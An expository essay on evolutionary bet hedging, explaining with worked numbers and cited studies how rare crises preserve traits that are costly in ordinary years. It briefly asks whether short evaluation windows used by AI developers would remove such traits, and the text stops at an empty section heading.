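# Traits kept by rare crises: bet hedging, rare strong selection, and whether short evaluation windows would remove such traits from AI systems

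## Why a costly trait can look useless

Natural selection sometimes preserves an inherited trait that makes its bearers slightly less successful in almost every generation. The trait persists because, once in many generations, conditions become so bad that most individuals without it die, while its bearers survive. Biologists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, when they developed a theory to explain why some seeds lie in the soil through a good growing season without germinating. They have since proposed examples among plants, crustaceans, fish and bacteria.

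### Traits, fitness, selection and drift

An inherited trait is a feature, such as beak depth or flowering date, that offspring tend to share with their parents because they receive the same hereditary material, called the genotype. Models usually track only the one or two genes relevant to the question and treat all individuals with the same version of those genes as one type. The phenotype is the set of features an organism actually develops. A plant with a genotype for tall growth stays short in poor soil, so two plants can share a genotype and differ in phenotype. They can differ even in the same soil. According to *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, researchers have measured individuality in organisms from bacteria to humans where neither genes nor environment varied.

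Fitness is the factor by which a type multiplies from one generation to the next. If 100 birds of one type leave 120 offspring that reach breeding age, that type's fitness is 1.2; if 100 birds of another type leave 90, its fitness is 0.9. Fitness depends on the environment, so the same birds may have a fitness of 1.2 in a mild year and 0.2 in a hard one. Biologists also use the word for other quantities. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) separates short-term values, such as the expected number of surviving offspring, from long-term results, such as the chance that a type takes over. A modeller assigns the short-term values to each type at the start but has to derive the long-term results. Much of the puzzle about costly traits comes from treating a short-term value as though it determined the long-term result.

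Natural selection is the change in each type's share of a population caused by inherited differences in fitness. A type's share in the next generation equals its present share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. If the two kinds of bird above each start as half the population, the average fitness is 1.05, and the fitter type rises to about 57% in one generation and about 95% after ten if their fitnesses stay the same. Selection can also be much more abrupt. *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* (Heinen, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 517 natural lineages of thale cress, a small weed common in laboratories, from two regions with different climates. Under hot and dry conditions, only lineages from the warmer, drier region survived and reproduced.

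Chance also changes how common a variant (a version of a gene) is. If only four birds carry a variant and a storm wrecks the nests of three of them, the variant becomes less common for reasons unrelated to its effects. Biologists call such changes random drift. Drift is strongest in small populations, where a single accident affects a larger proportion of individuals.

Selection and drift together can carry a variant to fixation, where every member of the population has it, or to loss, where none does. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population of 20, in which a new variant has a fitness of 1.125 against 1 for the rest. Despite this large advantage, the variant reaches fixation only about one time in four and is otherwise lost. A variant with no effect on fitness would reach fixation one time in twenty. Loss is hard to undo because a lost variant returns only through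 a new mutation or a migrant from elsewhere, so a protective variant lost before a disaster may be missing when the disaster comes.

### What ordinary years show

A trait with a cost and no benefit should disappear. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* surveyed students about why a lineage loses something like a working eye. About 40% of participants picked the best explanation, that the benefits no longer justify the cost of upkeep, while roughly a third of the secondary-school students blamed disuse, a common misconception. Even someone who gives the correct answer can misjudge a trait that helps only in rare crises, because they may never have been present when its benefits appeared.

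Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, simulated birds that nest in riverside reeds and inherit the height at which they build, from 0 at the ground to 1 at the top of the reeds. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, so a nest at height *z* has a success of 1 − *z*. A flood destroys every nest below height 0.4. In a dry year, ground nesters score 1, while birds that build just above the flood line score 0.6.

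Suppose that a flood comes in one year out of ten, and that a biologist watches the colony for five summers. The chance that all five are dry is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In that case, the biologist sees high nesters lose two fifths of their young every year and get no benefit. If the two kinds of bird began in equal numbers, high nesters make up only about 7% of the colony by the end of the study. The forecast that they will soon be gone fits every observation. Then a flood covers the whole colony. The ground nesters raise no young, and the next generation descends entirely from the high nesters, provided that some are left.

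The biologist might be right that the trait is useless. In Haaland and Botero's simulations, building above the flood line evolved where floods were frequent and hit most of the colony at once, and birds had few nesting attempts in a lifetime. Where birds nested several times, or where a typical flood spared part of the colony, ground nesting evolved instead, as if floods did not exist. Observations from ordinary years alone are not enough to tell whether a trait is useless.

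A model that leaves out rare bad years can lead to the same mistake. Smith and colleagues modeled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate in a given year or wait in the soil, at some risk of dying there. If every year is good, types that germinate more readily displace those that germinate less readily, and the best strategy is for every seed to sprout at once. Once the model includes drought years in which sprouted seeds leave no offspring, a type whose seeds all sprout dies out in the first drought.

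A longer study helps to show the value of such a trait only if the observer also combines the years correctly. Simons (2002), in *The continuity of microevolution and macroevolution*, illustrates this with *Lobelia inflata*, a herb that can live for several seasons as a frost-hardy rosette of leaves before it sends up a flowering stalk. Once a plant has begun its stalk, it must set seed before the frost. Plants that start fairly late do best in an average season but may leave no offspring in a short one. Simons drew the fate of lineages with different last starting dates against 463 years of environmental variation, taken from the growth rings of 27 white spruces in the Yukon. The lineage with the highest average fitness over the 463 years leaves no descendants, while a more cautious lineage, which stops starting new stalks earlier in the season, persists. The tree rings are data, but the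 lineages are schematic, and nobody observed them evolve. The logic holds without them because growth factors multiply across generations, so one factor near zero can cancel a long run of good ones even though it barely lowers an ordinary average.

Biologists often describe a cautious plant as sacrificing success in good years for safety in bad ones. Simons calls this a fallacy, arguing that natural selection never maximised success within a single generation, so the cautious plant gives up nothing that counts. The objection is fair, so "costly" here can only mean that a trait reduces success in ordinary conditions. A comparison confined to those conditions will always find that cost.

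### Insurance traits, crises and evaluation windows

An *insurance trait* is an inherited trait that lowers success in ordinary conditions and raises it in a rare crisis. High nesting is an example wherever floods occur. "Insurance" also has an established meaning that differs from this one. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, use it for adaptations to variation within one lifetime, as when a bird lays a spare egg in case another fails to hatch. An insurance trait, by contrast, may bring most of its bearers no benefit in their own lifetimes, because the benefit goes to descendants many generations later.

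A *crisis* is a rare period, such as a drought or an antibiotic dose, in which survival differs sharply between types. Severity alone does not make an event a crisis. Heinen and colleagues, who review extreme climatic events, count an event as extreme if it is rare, passes some threshold of intensity, or does great damage. A flood that drowned high and low nests alike would be extreme by all three standards, but it would not be a crisis because it would leave each type's share of the population unchanged. A cold spell that struck a population of green anole lizards does qualify. *Using temporal genomics to understand contemporary climate change responses in wildlife* reports that Campbell-Staton and colleagues had happened to sample that population a few months earlier, which gave them a baseline to compare the survivors with, and that they found rapid, strong selection on cold tolerance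 when they returned.

An *evaluation window* is the length of time, or the number of trials, over which a person or process compares competitors before keeping some and dropping others. A plant breeder who grows twenty varieties for three seasons and then sows only the best one has an evaluation window of three seasons. The field biologist's five summers are a similar window, except that the biologist drops explanations rather than competitors. Heinen and colleagues note that most studies of extreme events are short-term.

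The rarer a crisis is, the longer an observer must watch to have a good chance of seeing one. If a crisis strikes each year with the same probability *p*, independently of other years, a window of *n* years contains no crisis with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the one-in-ten flood, an observer needs 29 summers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a one-in-a-hundred event, the observer needs about 300. Natural selection has no such fixed window. The shares of the types shift a little each generation, and a losing type can linger in small numbers for a long time, whereas the breeder discards nineteen varieties on a single day.

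### Two ways in which crises keep a trait

Rare crises can preserve protective traits in a population in two ways, which are often confused because both involve bad years and a minority that survives them.

In one mechanism, a population contains several inherited variants, and successive crises make different ones more common. For example, deep beaks spread after one drought and small beaks after another. Biologists call selection that changes direction or strength in this way fluctuating selection. They call the population's response adaptive tracking because its inherited makeup follows the conditions. The differences between individuals persist, though no individual is suited to all conditions.

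In the other route, usually called bet hedging, a single genotype always carries the protection. Its bearers may all be equally cautious, like the *Lobelia* plants that never start a late stalk, or the genotype may produce several kinds of offspring, some of them suited to a crisis that may not come.

Genetic samples from before and after a crisis can help distinguish adaptive tracking from bet hedging. Under adaptive tracking, the survivors differ genetically from the dead, and their offspring inherit the difference. When a bet-hedging genotype produces several kinds of offspring, the survivors and the dead can be genetically identical, and the survivors' descendants show the original mixture again.

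Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated organisms that inherited a degree of insulation against heat and cold, together with genes that could make the insulation respond to a cue or vary by chance. The temperature rose and fell in cycles. The modellers varied how many generations a cycle lasted and how well the cue predicted the temperature, and ran each combination 100 times for 50,000 generations. When the cue was reliable, the organisms mostly evolved to adjust their insulation to it. When the cue was poor and cycles lasted for many generations, new mutations for thicker or thinner insulation had time to arise and spread, though they always lagged somewhat behind the temperature. When the cue was poor and cycles were shorter, the organisms evolved either a fixed, middling insulation or a genotype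 that produced heavily and lightly insulated offspring at random. Because the model used regular cycles rather than rare disasters, it bears more on the pace of change than on its rarity.

Adaptive tracking does not reliably keep variants in a population. If large beaks do better in some years and small beaks in others, the two sizes may not both persist. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of theory, reports that random fluctuations around a constant average do not significantly increase genetic variation compared with steady selection for the average. The exception is a species with a refuge from selection, where an unfavoured variant can survive the bad years. The refuge can be dormant seeds, resting eggs, or long-lived adults in a population where only the young face the danger.

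Fluctuating selection can also produce bet hedging. In Simons's account, a cautious genotype evolves only through repeated reversals in selection. Runs of long seasons raise the share of late starters, and runs of short seasons lower it. Over many such swings, the cautious genotype persists even though it never does best in a long season. A biologist who followed the herb for a decade would correctly see fluctuating selection over that period.

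Biologists usually use each of the three best-known cases to illustrate one of the routes. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, droughts in different decades favoured ground finches with larger beaks and then with smaller ones, so the finches usually illustrate crises that favour different inherited variants in turn. Some seeds of desert annuals, plants that live for a single season, stay dormant even in a year fit for growth, and they usually illustrate one genotype that spreads its offspring over good and bad years. Persister cells are the few members of a genetically uniform bacterial population that have stopped growing and so survive an antibiotic dose that kills the rest. They too usually illustrate a single protected genotype.

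Developers of AI systems also compare competing systems over short evaluation windows, on tests that may contain no crisis, and keep the best scorers. Would this selection remove traits that slightly lower scores on every ordinary test and matter only in a rare emergency?

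## Long-run growth and the weight of rare bad years

Growth factors multiply across generations, so a lineage (all the descendants of one ancestor) that doubles in one generation and triples in the next has grown sixfold. An ordinary average of the yearly factors describes this growth badly, and more so as the factors vary more. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares a lineage whose factors alternate between 2 and 3 with one whose factors alternate between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but after six generations the steadier lineage has 216 members for every founder and the other has 64.

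The average that gives the right total is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the factors for *n* generations. It is about 2.45 for the steadier lineage and 2.0 for the other. Averaging the logarithms of the factors and converting back gives the same number, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, a halving cancels a doubling, and a fall to a tenth cancels a tenfold rise. In an ordinary average, by contrast, a year at 3.9 makes up for a year at 0.1, because the two average 2.

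The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, gives the expected size of a lineage, but expected size can be a poor guide to what will happen. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain. Suppose a lineage triples in good years and shrinks to a fifth of its size in bad ones, and each year is equally likely to be good or bad. The arithmetic mean is 1.6, so after ten years the expected size is about 110 times the starting size. But a lineage with five good years and five bad ones has shrunk to 8% of its starting size. Most of the expected size comes from the roughly one lineage in a hundred that has nine or ten good years.

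### The plain type and the insured type

Consider two types of an organism that breeds once a year, a plain type without an insurance trait and an insured type with one. In an ordinary year the plain type multiplies by 2.0 and the insured type by 1.9. In a crisis year the plain type multiplies by 0.1 and the insured type by 0.8. A crisis strikes at random in one year out of 20.

If each type starts with one founder, then after 19 ordinary years the plain type has about 524,000 members and the insured type about 198,000. A crisis in the 20th year reduces them to about 52,000 and 158,000, leaving the insured type about three times as numerous. The final numbers would be the same if the crisis came in any other year, because the yearly growth factors are multiplied together.

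No real population doubles every year for long. But if crowding removes the same proportion of both types, it doesn't change the ratio between them, which is what selection acts on. The growth factors can then describe a crowded population as well as an expanding one.

The arithmetic mean is 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.905 for the plain type and 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 1.845 for the insured type. The geometric means are 2.0^0.95 × 0.1^0.05 ≈ 1.72 and 1.9^0.95 × 0.8^0.05 ≈ 1.82, respectively. The plain type therefore has the higher arithmetic mean, but the insured type has the higher geometric mean.

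By the arithmetic mean, the trait is beneficial only if crises occur more often than one year in 8. The trait loses 0.1 in an ordinary year and gains 0.7 in a crisis year. If *p* is the chance of a crisis in any year, the loss and gain cancel when 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.125.

Under the geometric mean, only the ratio between the two types' growth matters. In an ordinary year the plain type gains on the insured type by a factor of 2.0/1.9, whose natural logarithm is 0.0513. In a crisis the insured type gains by a factor of 8, whose logarithm is 2.079, so one crisis cancels the plain type's gains from about 40 ordinary years. The two types grow equally fast in the long run when 0.0513 × (1 − *p*) = 2.079 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.024, or about one crisis every 42 years.

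| Crisis frequency | Arithmetic mean, plain | Arithmetic mean, insured | Geometric mean, plain | Geometric mean, insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 5 | 1.620 | 1.680 | 1.099 | 1.598 |
| 1 year in 8 | 1.763 | 1.763 | 1.375 | 1.705 |
| 1 year in 20 | 1.905 | 1.845 | 1.722 | 1.820 |
| 1 year in 42 | 1.955 | 1.874 | 1.862 | 1.861 |
| 1 year in 100 | 1.981 | 1.889 | 1.941 | 1.884 |

If crises come more often than one year in 8, the insured type has more offspring per year on average than the plain type and also grows faster in the long run. If they come less often than one year in 42, it does worse on both measures. Between those frequencies, the insured type has fewer offspring per year on average but still displaces the plain type in the long run.

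The geometric mean is also far more sensitive to how bad the crisis is. If a crisis cut the plain type to 0.01 instead of 0.1, its arithmetic mean would fall only from 1.905 to 1.9005, while its geometric mean would fall from 1.72 to 1.53. The break-even frequency would move from one year in 8 to one in 9 on the arithmetic mean, but from one in 42 to one in 86 on the geometric mean.

Averages can mislead about shares of the population too. *Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012), a review of the theory, explains that the expected change in a type's share depends on how common the type is, even when neither type's growth factors change. In the running example, a few plain individuals in an insured population increase their share by about 5% in an ordinary year and lose seven eighths of it in a crisis. Their share rises by 0.6% a year on the arithmetic average but falls by about 5.5% a year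 when calculated from the average logarithm, and they dwindle away over many crises.

### When the variance is a good enough summary

Biologists and economists often replace the geometric mean with an approximation that needs only the arithmetic mean μ and the variance σ², the average squared distance of the yearly factors from μ:

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ² / 2μ

The formula follows from writing each year's factor as μ(1 + *x*), where *x* is that year's proportional deviation from the mean. When *x* is small, the logarithm of 1 + *x* is close to *x* − *x*²/2. Over many years, *x* averages zero and *x*² averages σ²/μ². The average logarithm is therefore about ln μ − σ²/2μ², and converting back from logarithms gives the formula. This is why selection is often said to penalise variance.

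The formula works well for moderate swings. For Stearns's two lineages it gives 2.45 and 2.05, against true values of 2.449 and 2.0. Stearns also cites a test by Young and Trent on 233 series of stock values, each 60 periods long, where this formula and four alternatives were all well within 1% of the true geometric mean.

In the running example, the approximation wrongly favors the plain type, giving it 1.860 against 1.829 for the insured type. It also puts the break-even frequency at about one year in 14, when the correct figure is one in 42. The error comes from the crisis year, when the plain type's factor is 95% below its mean. The true logarithm of that drop is −2.95, but the two terms that the approximation keeps add up to only −1.40, so it misses more than half of the loss. Squaring a deviation also removes its sign, so a rare disaster and an equally large gain lower the estimate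 by the same amount. Insurance traits matter when rare deviations are large and downward, and in those cases one has to average the logarithms themselves.

### From a merchant's cargo to annual plants

The geometric mean was used in the theory of risk long before anyone applied it to evolution. The earliest use Stearns could find is in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, published in Latin in 1738 and in English translation in 1954. Bernoulli imagined a merchant in St Petersburg who has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles at home. Five ships in every hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so on the ordinary average the merchant should decline the insurance. Bernoulli instead multiplied the merchant's possible final fortunes together, each raised to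 the power of its probability, and compared the result with the insured fortune. By that rule, a merchant with less than about 5,043 rubles of other wealth should buy the insurance, and a richer one should not.

The chance of disaster is one in 20, as in the running example, and the insurance again costs more than it returns on average. But Bernoulli's reason for the rule was psychological, so it doesn't apply to plants. He assumed that the value of a small gain to a person is inversely proportional to what that person already has, and a logarithm follows from that assumption.

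J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, later gave a reason that does carry over to organisms. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he argued that a gambler who repeatedly stakes part of the same capital should maximise its expected logarithm, whatever value he attaches to money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so by the law of large numbers their average settles near its expected value. Kelly added that a gambler whose wife let him bet one dollar a week, but never reinvest his winnings, should maximise the ordinary average instead. Organisms are always like the gambler who reinvests, because this year's offspring are next year's parents.

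Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled an annual plant with dormant seeds, much as Smith and colleagues later did. He worked out the fraction of seeds that should germinate to maximise the long-term growth rate. According to Stearns, Cohen noted the analogy with investment, but John Gillespie's work a few years later shows no trace of economics. In papers published in 1973 and 1974, Gillespie showed that selection penalises variation in offspring number between generations, when everyone has a good or a bad year together, in a population of any size. When the variation is within generations, with some individuals doing well while others do badly, the penalty shrinks as the population grows.

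### Risk that a whole lineage shares

Gillespie's distinction changes which type grows faster in the running example. Suppose each individual still faces a one-in-20 chance of a crisis every year, but the crises now strike individuals independently, as when a burrow collapses or a nest floods. In a large plain lineage, about 5% of the members meet a crisis each year, so the lineage grows by a factor of almost exactly 1.905 a year. The insured lineage grows by a factor of 1.845. After 20 years the plain type is ahead by a factor of about 1.9, whereas with shared crises it was behind by a factor of 3.

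When misfortunes are independent, some individuals' good luck makes up for others' bad luck within the same generation, and the lineage's growth depends on its arithmetic mean fitness. When misfortunes hit everyone at once, there are no lucky individuals to make up for the losses. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate this with a mother who lays two eggs, either in one nest or in two, where each nest has an even chance of flooding. Spreading the eggs makes her number of surviving chicks less variable but leaves the average at one. They argue that in a large population this gives almost no advantage if nests flood independently, so selection would work against building a second nest if doing so lowered average fitness even slightly.

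Bernoulli's paper shows the same effect. He imagined a man with 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats of goods overseas, where one ship in ten sinks. By the geometric rule, the cargo is worth 6,751 ducats if it all travels in one ship and 7,033 if he divides it between two. As he adds more ships, the value approaches 7,200 ducats, the ordinary average. The calculation assumes the ships sink independently, and dividing the cargo would gain him nothing if they always sank together.

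Most real crises lie somewhere between private misfortune and total catastrophe. In this example, each individual's risk is still one in 20 a year, and the survivors of a crisis mix and breed across the whole area. If a crisis comes one year in 16 and strikes four fifths of each type, the two types grow almost equally fast, both at about 1.83. A refuge that shelters a fifth of the plain type is therefore enough to remove the whole advantage of insurance. If a crisis comes one year in ten and strikes half of each type, the plain type grows faster, at 1.88 against 1.84. The same effect appeared in Haaland and Botero's simulated bird colonies, where high nests evolved only if floods hit most of the colony at once.

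A single formula covers the whole range. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, considered a population of fixed size *N* and asked which of two genotypes is likely to take over. For genotypes that leave about one surviving offspring per individual, the one with the higher value of the following expression tends to win:

μ − ρη²/2 − (1 − ρ)η²/*N*

Here μ is the average number of offspring and η² is the variance in offspring number across all individuals and years. The correlation ρ measures how much two members of the genotype succeed or fail together. The full variance counts when ρ is 1, whatever the population size, but only 1/*N* of it counts when ρ is 0, which is negligible in a large population.

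Schreiber applied this to plants in a place where wet and dry conditions are equally likely. A wet specialist scores 1.0 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones, an average of 0.800. Another genotype produces 75% wet specialists and 25% dry specialists, and scores about 0.89 in wet conditions and 0.70 in dry ones, an average of 0.794. If conditions vary from plant to plant within every year, the wet specialist wins. If the whole population gets the same weather each year, the mixed genotype wins, with a long-run score of 0.789 against 0.780. In a population of 500, the mixed genotype starts to win when the correlation between the conditions of two plants reaches about 0.4. In larger populations, it starts to win at a lower correlation.

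The mixed genotype succeeds because its ρ is low. Its individual members have outcomes as variable as those of the wet specialist, but some of them suit the weather in any given year, so they do not all fail together. This strategy is called diversified bet hedging. A genotype can also lower η² by making every member cautious, as the insured type does, which is called conservative bet hedging.

### Matching proportions to probabilities

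Working out how a lineage should divide its offspring between kinds suited to different conditions is the same problem as working out how Kelly's gambler should divide his money. He receives tips about the results of games over an unreliable private wire and can bet at even odds. If the tips are right 95% of the time, staking everything on each one gives the highest average return, multiplying his money by 1.9 per bet, but the first wrong tip ruins him. Kelly showed that he should stake 90%. At even odds, this is equivalent to placing 95% of his money on the tipped result and 5% on the other, so the proportions equal the probabilities. His money then grows by a factor of about 1.64 per bet in the long run. With probability one, he will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes some other fraction, and stay ahead.

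Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give the biological version, which they take from earlier work by Brennan and Lo. Everyone in a generation meets the same conditions, and only individuals whose behaviour suits those conditions reproduce. Each of these leaves *m* offspring. If a fraction *f* of the lineage is prepared for a crisis, the lineage multiplies by *mf* in a crisis and by *m*(1 − *f*) otherwise. The average logarithm of growth is then

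ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

and it is highest when *f* = *p*. The rule that the proportions should equal the probabilities is called probability matching. With a crisis one year in 20, a lineage should prepare 5% of its members. The arithmetic mean is highest when it prepares none, and such a lineage dies out in the first crisis.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by choosing the wrong fraction its growth regret. It equals

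*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is the relative entropy, a standard measure in information theory of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when *f* = *p*, and for small errors it grows with the square of the error, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. For larger errors, when crises are rare, preparing too few members slows growth more than preparing too many by the same margin. With *p* at 5%, a lineage that prepares 1% of its members grows about 4% more slowly per generation than the best lineage, while one that prepares 9% grows about 1.1% more slowly.

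The difference in average log growth also determines how fast a better type spreads. In Lo and Zhao's model, a better-adapted lineage that starts out rare has an expected catch-up time of roughly the natural logarithm of its initial rarity divided by its growth advantage. With the running example's advantage of 0.055 a year, an insured type that starts as one individual in a million would need about 250 years to catch up with the plain type.

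Exact matching holds only if the unsuited kind leaves no offspring. In the running example, each kind leaves some offspring every year, and a genotype that produced both kinds would do best with about 86% insured offspring, even though crises come in only 5% of years. This mixture would grow only slightly faster than the fully insured type. The best mixture depends on both how often crises come and how much each kind loses in years that don't suit it.

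### Many crises and large populations

The geometric mean predicts the winner only over a period long enough to contain many crises, because only then does average log growth get close to its expected value. When crises are rare, this can take a very long time. Stearns, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, warns that risk-prone types can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. In the running example, the plain type has about a 12% chance of still being ahead after a century. The calculation also assumes that the odds of a crisis stay the same.

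The population must also be large. Starrfelt and Kokko point out that in a finite population, especially a small one, the geometric mean does not reliably predict which type will take over. Calculations with growth factors allow a lineage to shrink to any fraction of its size, but a lineage of five individuals that a crisis cuts to a tenth will usually have no survivors. The preprint *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) argues on similar grounds that average growth rate alone may not predict which strategy evolves.

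## What counts as bet hedging and what only resembles it

A genotype is a bet hedger, relative to some competitor, if it has a lower arithmetic mean fitness but its fitness varies so much less between generations that its geometric mean fitness is higher. Starrfelt and Kokko discuss Byrne and Keogh's study of frogs, in which some females mated with several males and spawned in different nests. Spreading the eggs resembles bet hedging because a whole nest can dry out, but these females also had more offspring on average, and that advantage is enough to explain the behaviour.

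The definition compares two types under a particular pattern of conditions, so the same trait can be bet hedging in one place and not in another. In the running example, the insured type is a bet hedger only when the frequency of crises falls between its two break-even frequencies, once in 42 years and once in 8 years.

### Playing safe and spreading risk

Starrfelt and Kokko explain the two kinds of bet hedging with an example from Seger and Brockmann (1987). Each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, the whole population gets the same weather, and plants have no advance cue to it. The last two columns of the table, which follow from Starrfelt and Kokko's equations, show how much a single plant's success varies and how strongly the success of two plants of the same genotype is correlated.

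| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Variance for one plant | Correlation between two plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 | 0.044 | 1 |
| Wet specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0 | undefined |
| Diversified (44% dry and 56% wet specialists) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

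The generalist is a conservative bet hedger. Its plants all do moderately well every year, and it replaces either specialist even though its arithmetic mean fitness is the lowest of the four genotypes. The diversified bet hedger produces both kinds of specialist in fixed proportions, whatever the weather, and replaces the other three genotypes. Strictly, it is a bet hedger only relative to the wet specialist, because its arithmetic mean fitness is higher than the dry specialist's.

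Starrfelt and Kokko argue that bet hedging involves a trade-off among three terms: a genotype's arithmetic mean fitness, the variance in fitness for one individual (σ²), and the correlation in fitness between two individuals (ρ). The trade-off is often described as one between mean and variance, but the genotype's variance is the product of σ² and ρ. A genotype can therefore make up for a lower arithmetic mean by reducing σ², as the generalist does, or by reducing ρ. A plant of the diversified genotype has a slightly higher σ² than a wet specialist, so the genotype's advantage over that specialist comes from its low ρ.

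Starrfelt and Kokko conclude that conservative and diversified bet hedging are the ends of a continuum, not exclusive alternatives. Their example contains a mixed case, because a diversified genotype that invades a population of dry specialists has both a lower variance in individual fitness (σ²) and a lower correlation in fitness between individuals (ρ) than the specialists.

Haaland and colleagues object that neither Starrfelt and Kokko nor later modellers explained how one genotype would combine the two methods. Because the generalist never beats the diversifier in models with only two kinds of year, they modelled a trait that varies continuously, such as the date on which a bird lays. A bird that lays too late raises weaker competitors, but one that lays too early may lose the whole brood. A genotype can hedge conservatively by shifting its average date later, and can also diversify by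 scattering its dates. In their calculations, the conservative shift shrinks as the adaptive scatter grows. This supports the idea of a continuum and shows that each method can partly replace the other.

### Plasticity

A plastic organism changes its form or behaviour in response to a cue, so a population that has met a mixture of cues contains a mixture of forms. To distinguish this from diversified bet hedging, a biologist can raise genetically identical individuals under different values of the suspected cue. If the proportions shift towards the form that will do better, the organism is plastic. If identical individuals in identical conditions still develop differently, that cue cannot explain the difference, although a cue the biologist has overlooked still might.

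Some organisms pass both tests. According to *Shifting Sugars and Shifting Paradigms*, yeast cells adjust to the sugar around them, but in certain strains and mixtures of glucose and galactose, some cells fully switch on the machinery for using galactose while others leave it off. Simons (2014) expects such combinations to be common, because changes in conditions are usually only partly predictable. In these cases, it is useful to measure how much variation remains after organisms have responded to the cue.

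### Insurance within one lifetime

A small bird in winter needs fat to survive a cold night, but extra weight makes it slower to escape a predator. Birds carry more fat when temperatures vary more. This resembles conservative bet hedging because they don't need the extra fat on most nights. But a bird lives through many nights, and a fairly fat bird may have the best average chance of surviving the winter. If so, the extra fat is insurance in Haaland and colleagues' sense, and it isn't bet hedging because it raises arithmetic mean fitness.

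They separate insurance from conservative bet hedging by calculating two optimal trait values. In their model, fitness falls steeply on one side of the peak and gently on the other. If individuals of one genotype scatter around their average, some fall on the steep side, so the best average lies a little way down the gentle side. When the scatter is as large as the width of the fitness curve, the best average is about 0.15 widths from the peak, and with twice that scatter it is 0.46 widths away. This shift is insurance. The second optimum is the average that maximises geometric mean fitness over generations in a changing environment, and only the further distance to it counts as conservative bet hedging.

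A field worker would therefore have to measure success across a range of trait values over many years, work out both optima, and see which one the population is nearer to. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) shows that how many times an animal makes a choice in its lifetime also matters. The paper compares a safe option that always yields 1.8 with a risky one that is equally likely to yield 0.2 or 3.8, an average of 2. If each animal chooses once in its life and all share the same luck, the risky option has a geometric mean of only 0.87, so the safe option does better. If the results of five choices add up before the animal breeds, the two options are about equal, and with more choices the risky option is better. Caution is therefore a better candidate for bet hedging in a decision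 an animal makes once than in something it does hundreds of times.

### Fluctuating selection on inherited variants

A population in which some individuals suit wet years and others suit dry ones may contain two genotypes, one for each form, or a single genotype that produces both. Comparing genetic samples from before and after a crisis can help tell these cases apart, as can founding a new line from a single individual and seeing whether both forms reappear. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, report that genetically identical cells switch back and forth between mobile and non-mobile forms, which a pair of fixed inherited variants could not do.

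The test can mislead if it stops after one generation. Yasui (2022), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered*, describes a possible strategy in which each mother produces only one kind of offspring, but different mothers of the same genotype produce different kinds. A field worker would find wet-adapted and dry-adapted families and could easily mistake the difference for a genetic one. The mistake would become clear only in the next generation, when the daughters of a single mother produced families of both kinds. In sexual species the test also requires inbred lines, because ordinary siblings differ genetically.

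### Noise and by-products

Development is never perfectly precise, so individuals of one genotype differ even if selection has never favoured the differences. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen complain that biologists often attribute any variation they observe to diversified bet hedging, without checking whether the variation lowers the genotype's variance in fitness at the expense of its mean fitness.

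One theoretical check is whether the best value of a trait varies enough for selection to favour scatter. For a trait whose success follows a bell curve, the variance of the best value between generations must exceed the squared width of the curve. Suppose a bird that lays five days from the best date has about 61% of the maximum success, which makes the width five days. If the best date shifts from year to year with a standard deviation of three days, selection favours birds that all lay near the average date, and any scatter is probably noise. If the standard deviation is ten days, selection favours scatter. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* also found such a threshold for variation over time in its simulations.

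A second check is whether the variation is greater where conditions are less predictable. Annual killifishes live in pools that dry out, and their embryos develop at different speeds, which might spread the risk of hatching at a bad time. But *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports no such link. That counts against bet hedging, at least as an explanation of differences between killifishes.

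Variation that is only a by-product is harder to rule out. Mejbel and Simons (2018, *Aberrant clones*) found that birth order affects life history in greater duckweed, a small floating plant that buds off copies of itself. A genotype might benefit from producing such varied offspring, but the variation could also be a by-product of the parent's ageing, with no benefit. The deciding evidence for bet hedging would be an experiment in which the varied genotype outgrew a more uniform one under fluctuating conditions.

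### Grading the evidence

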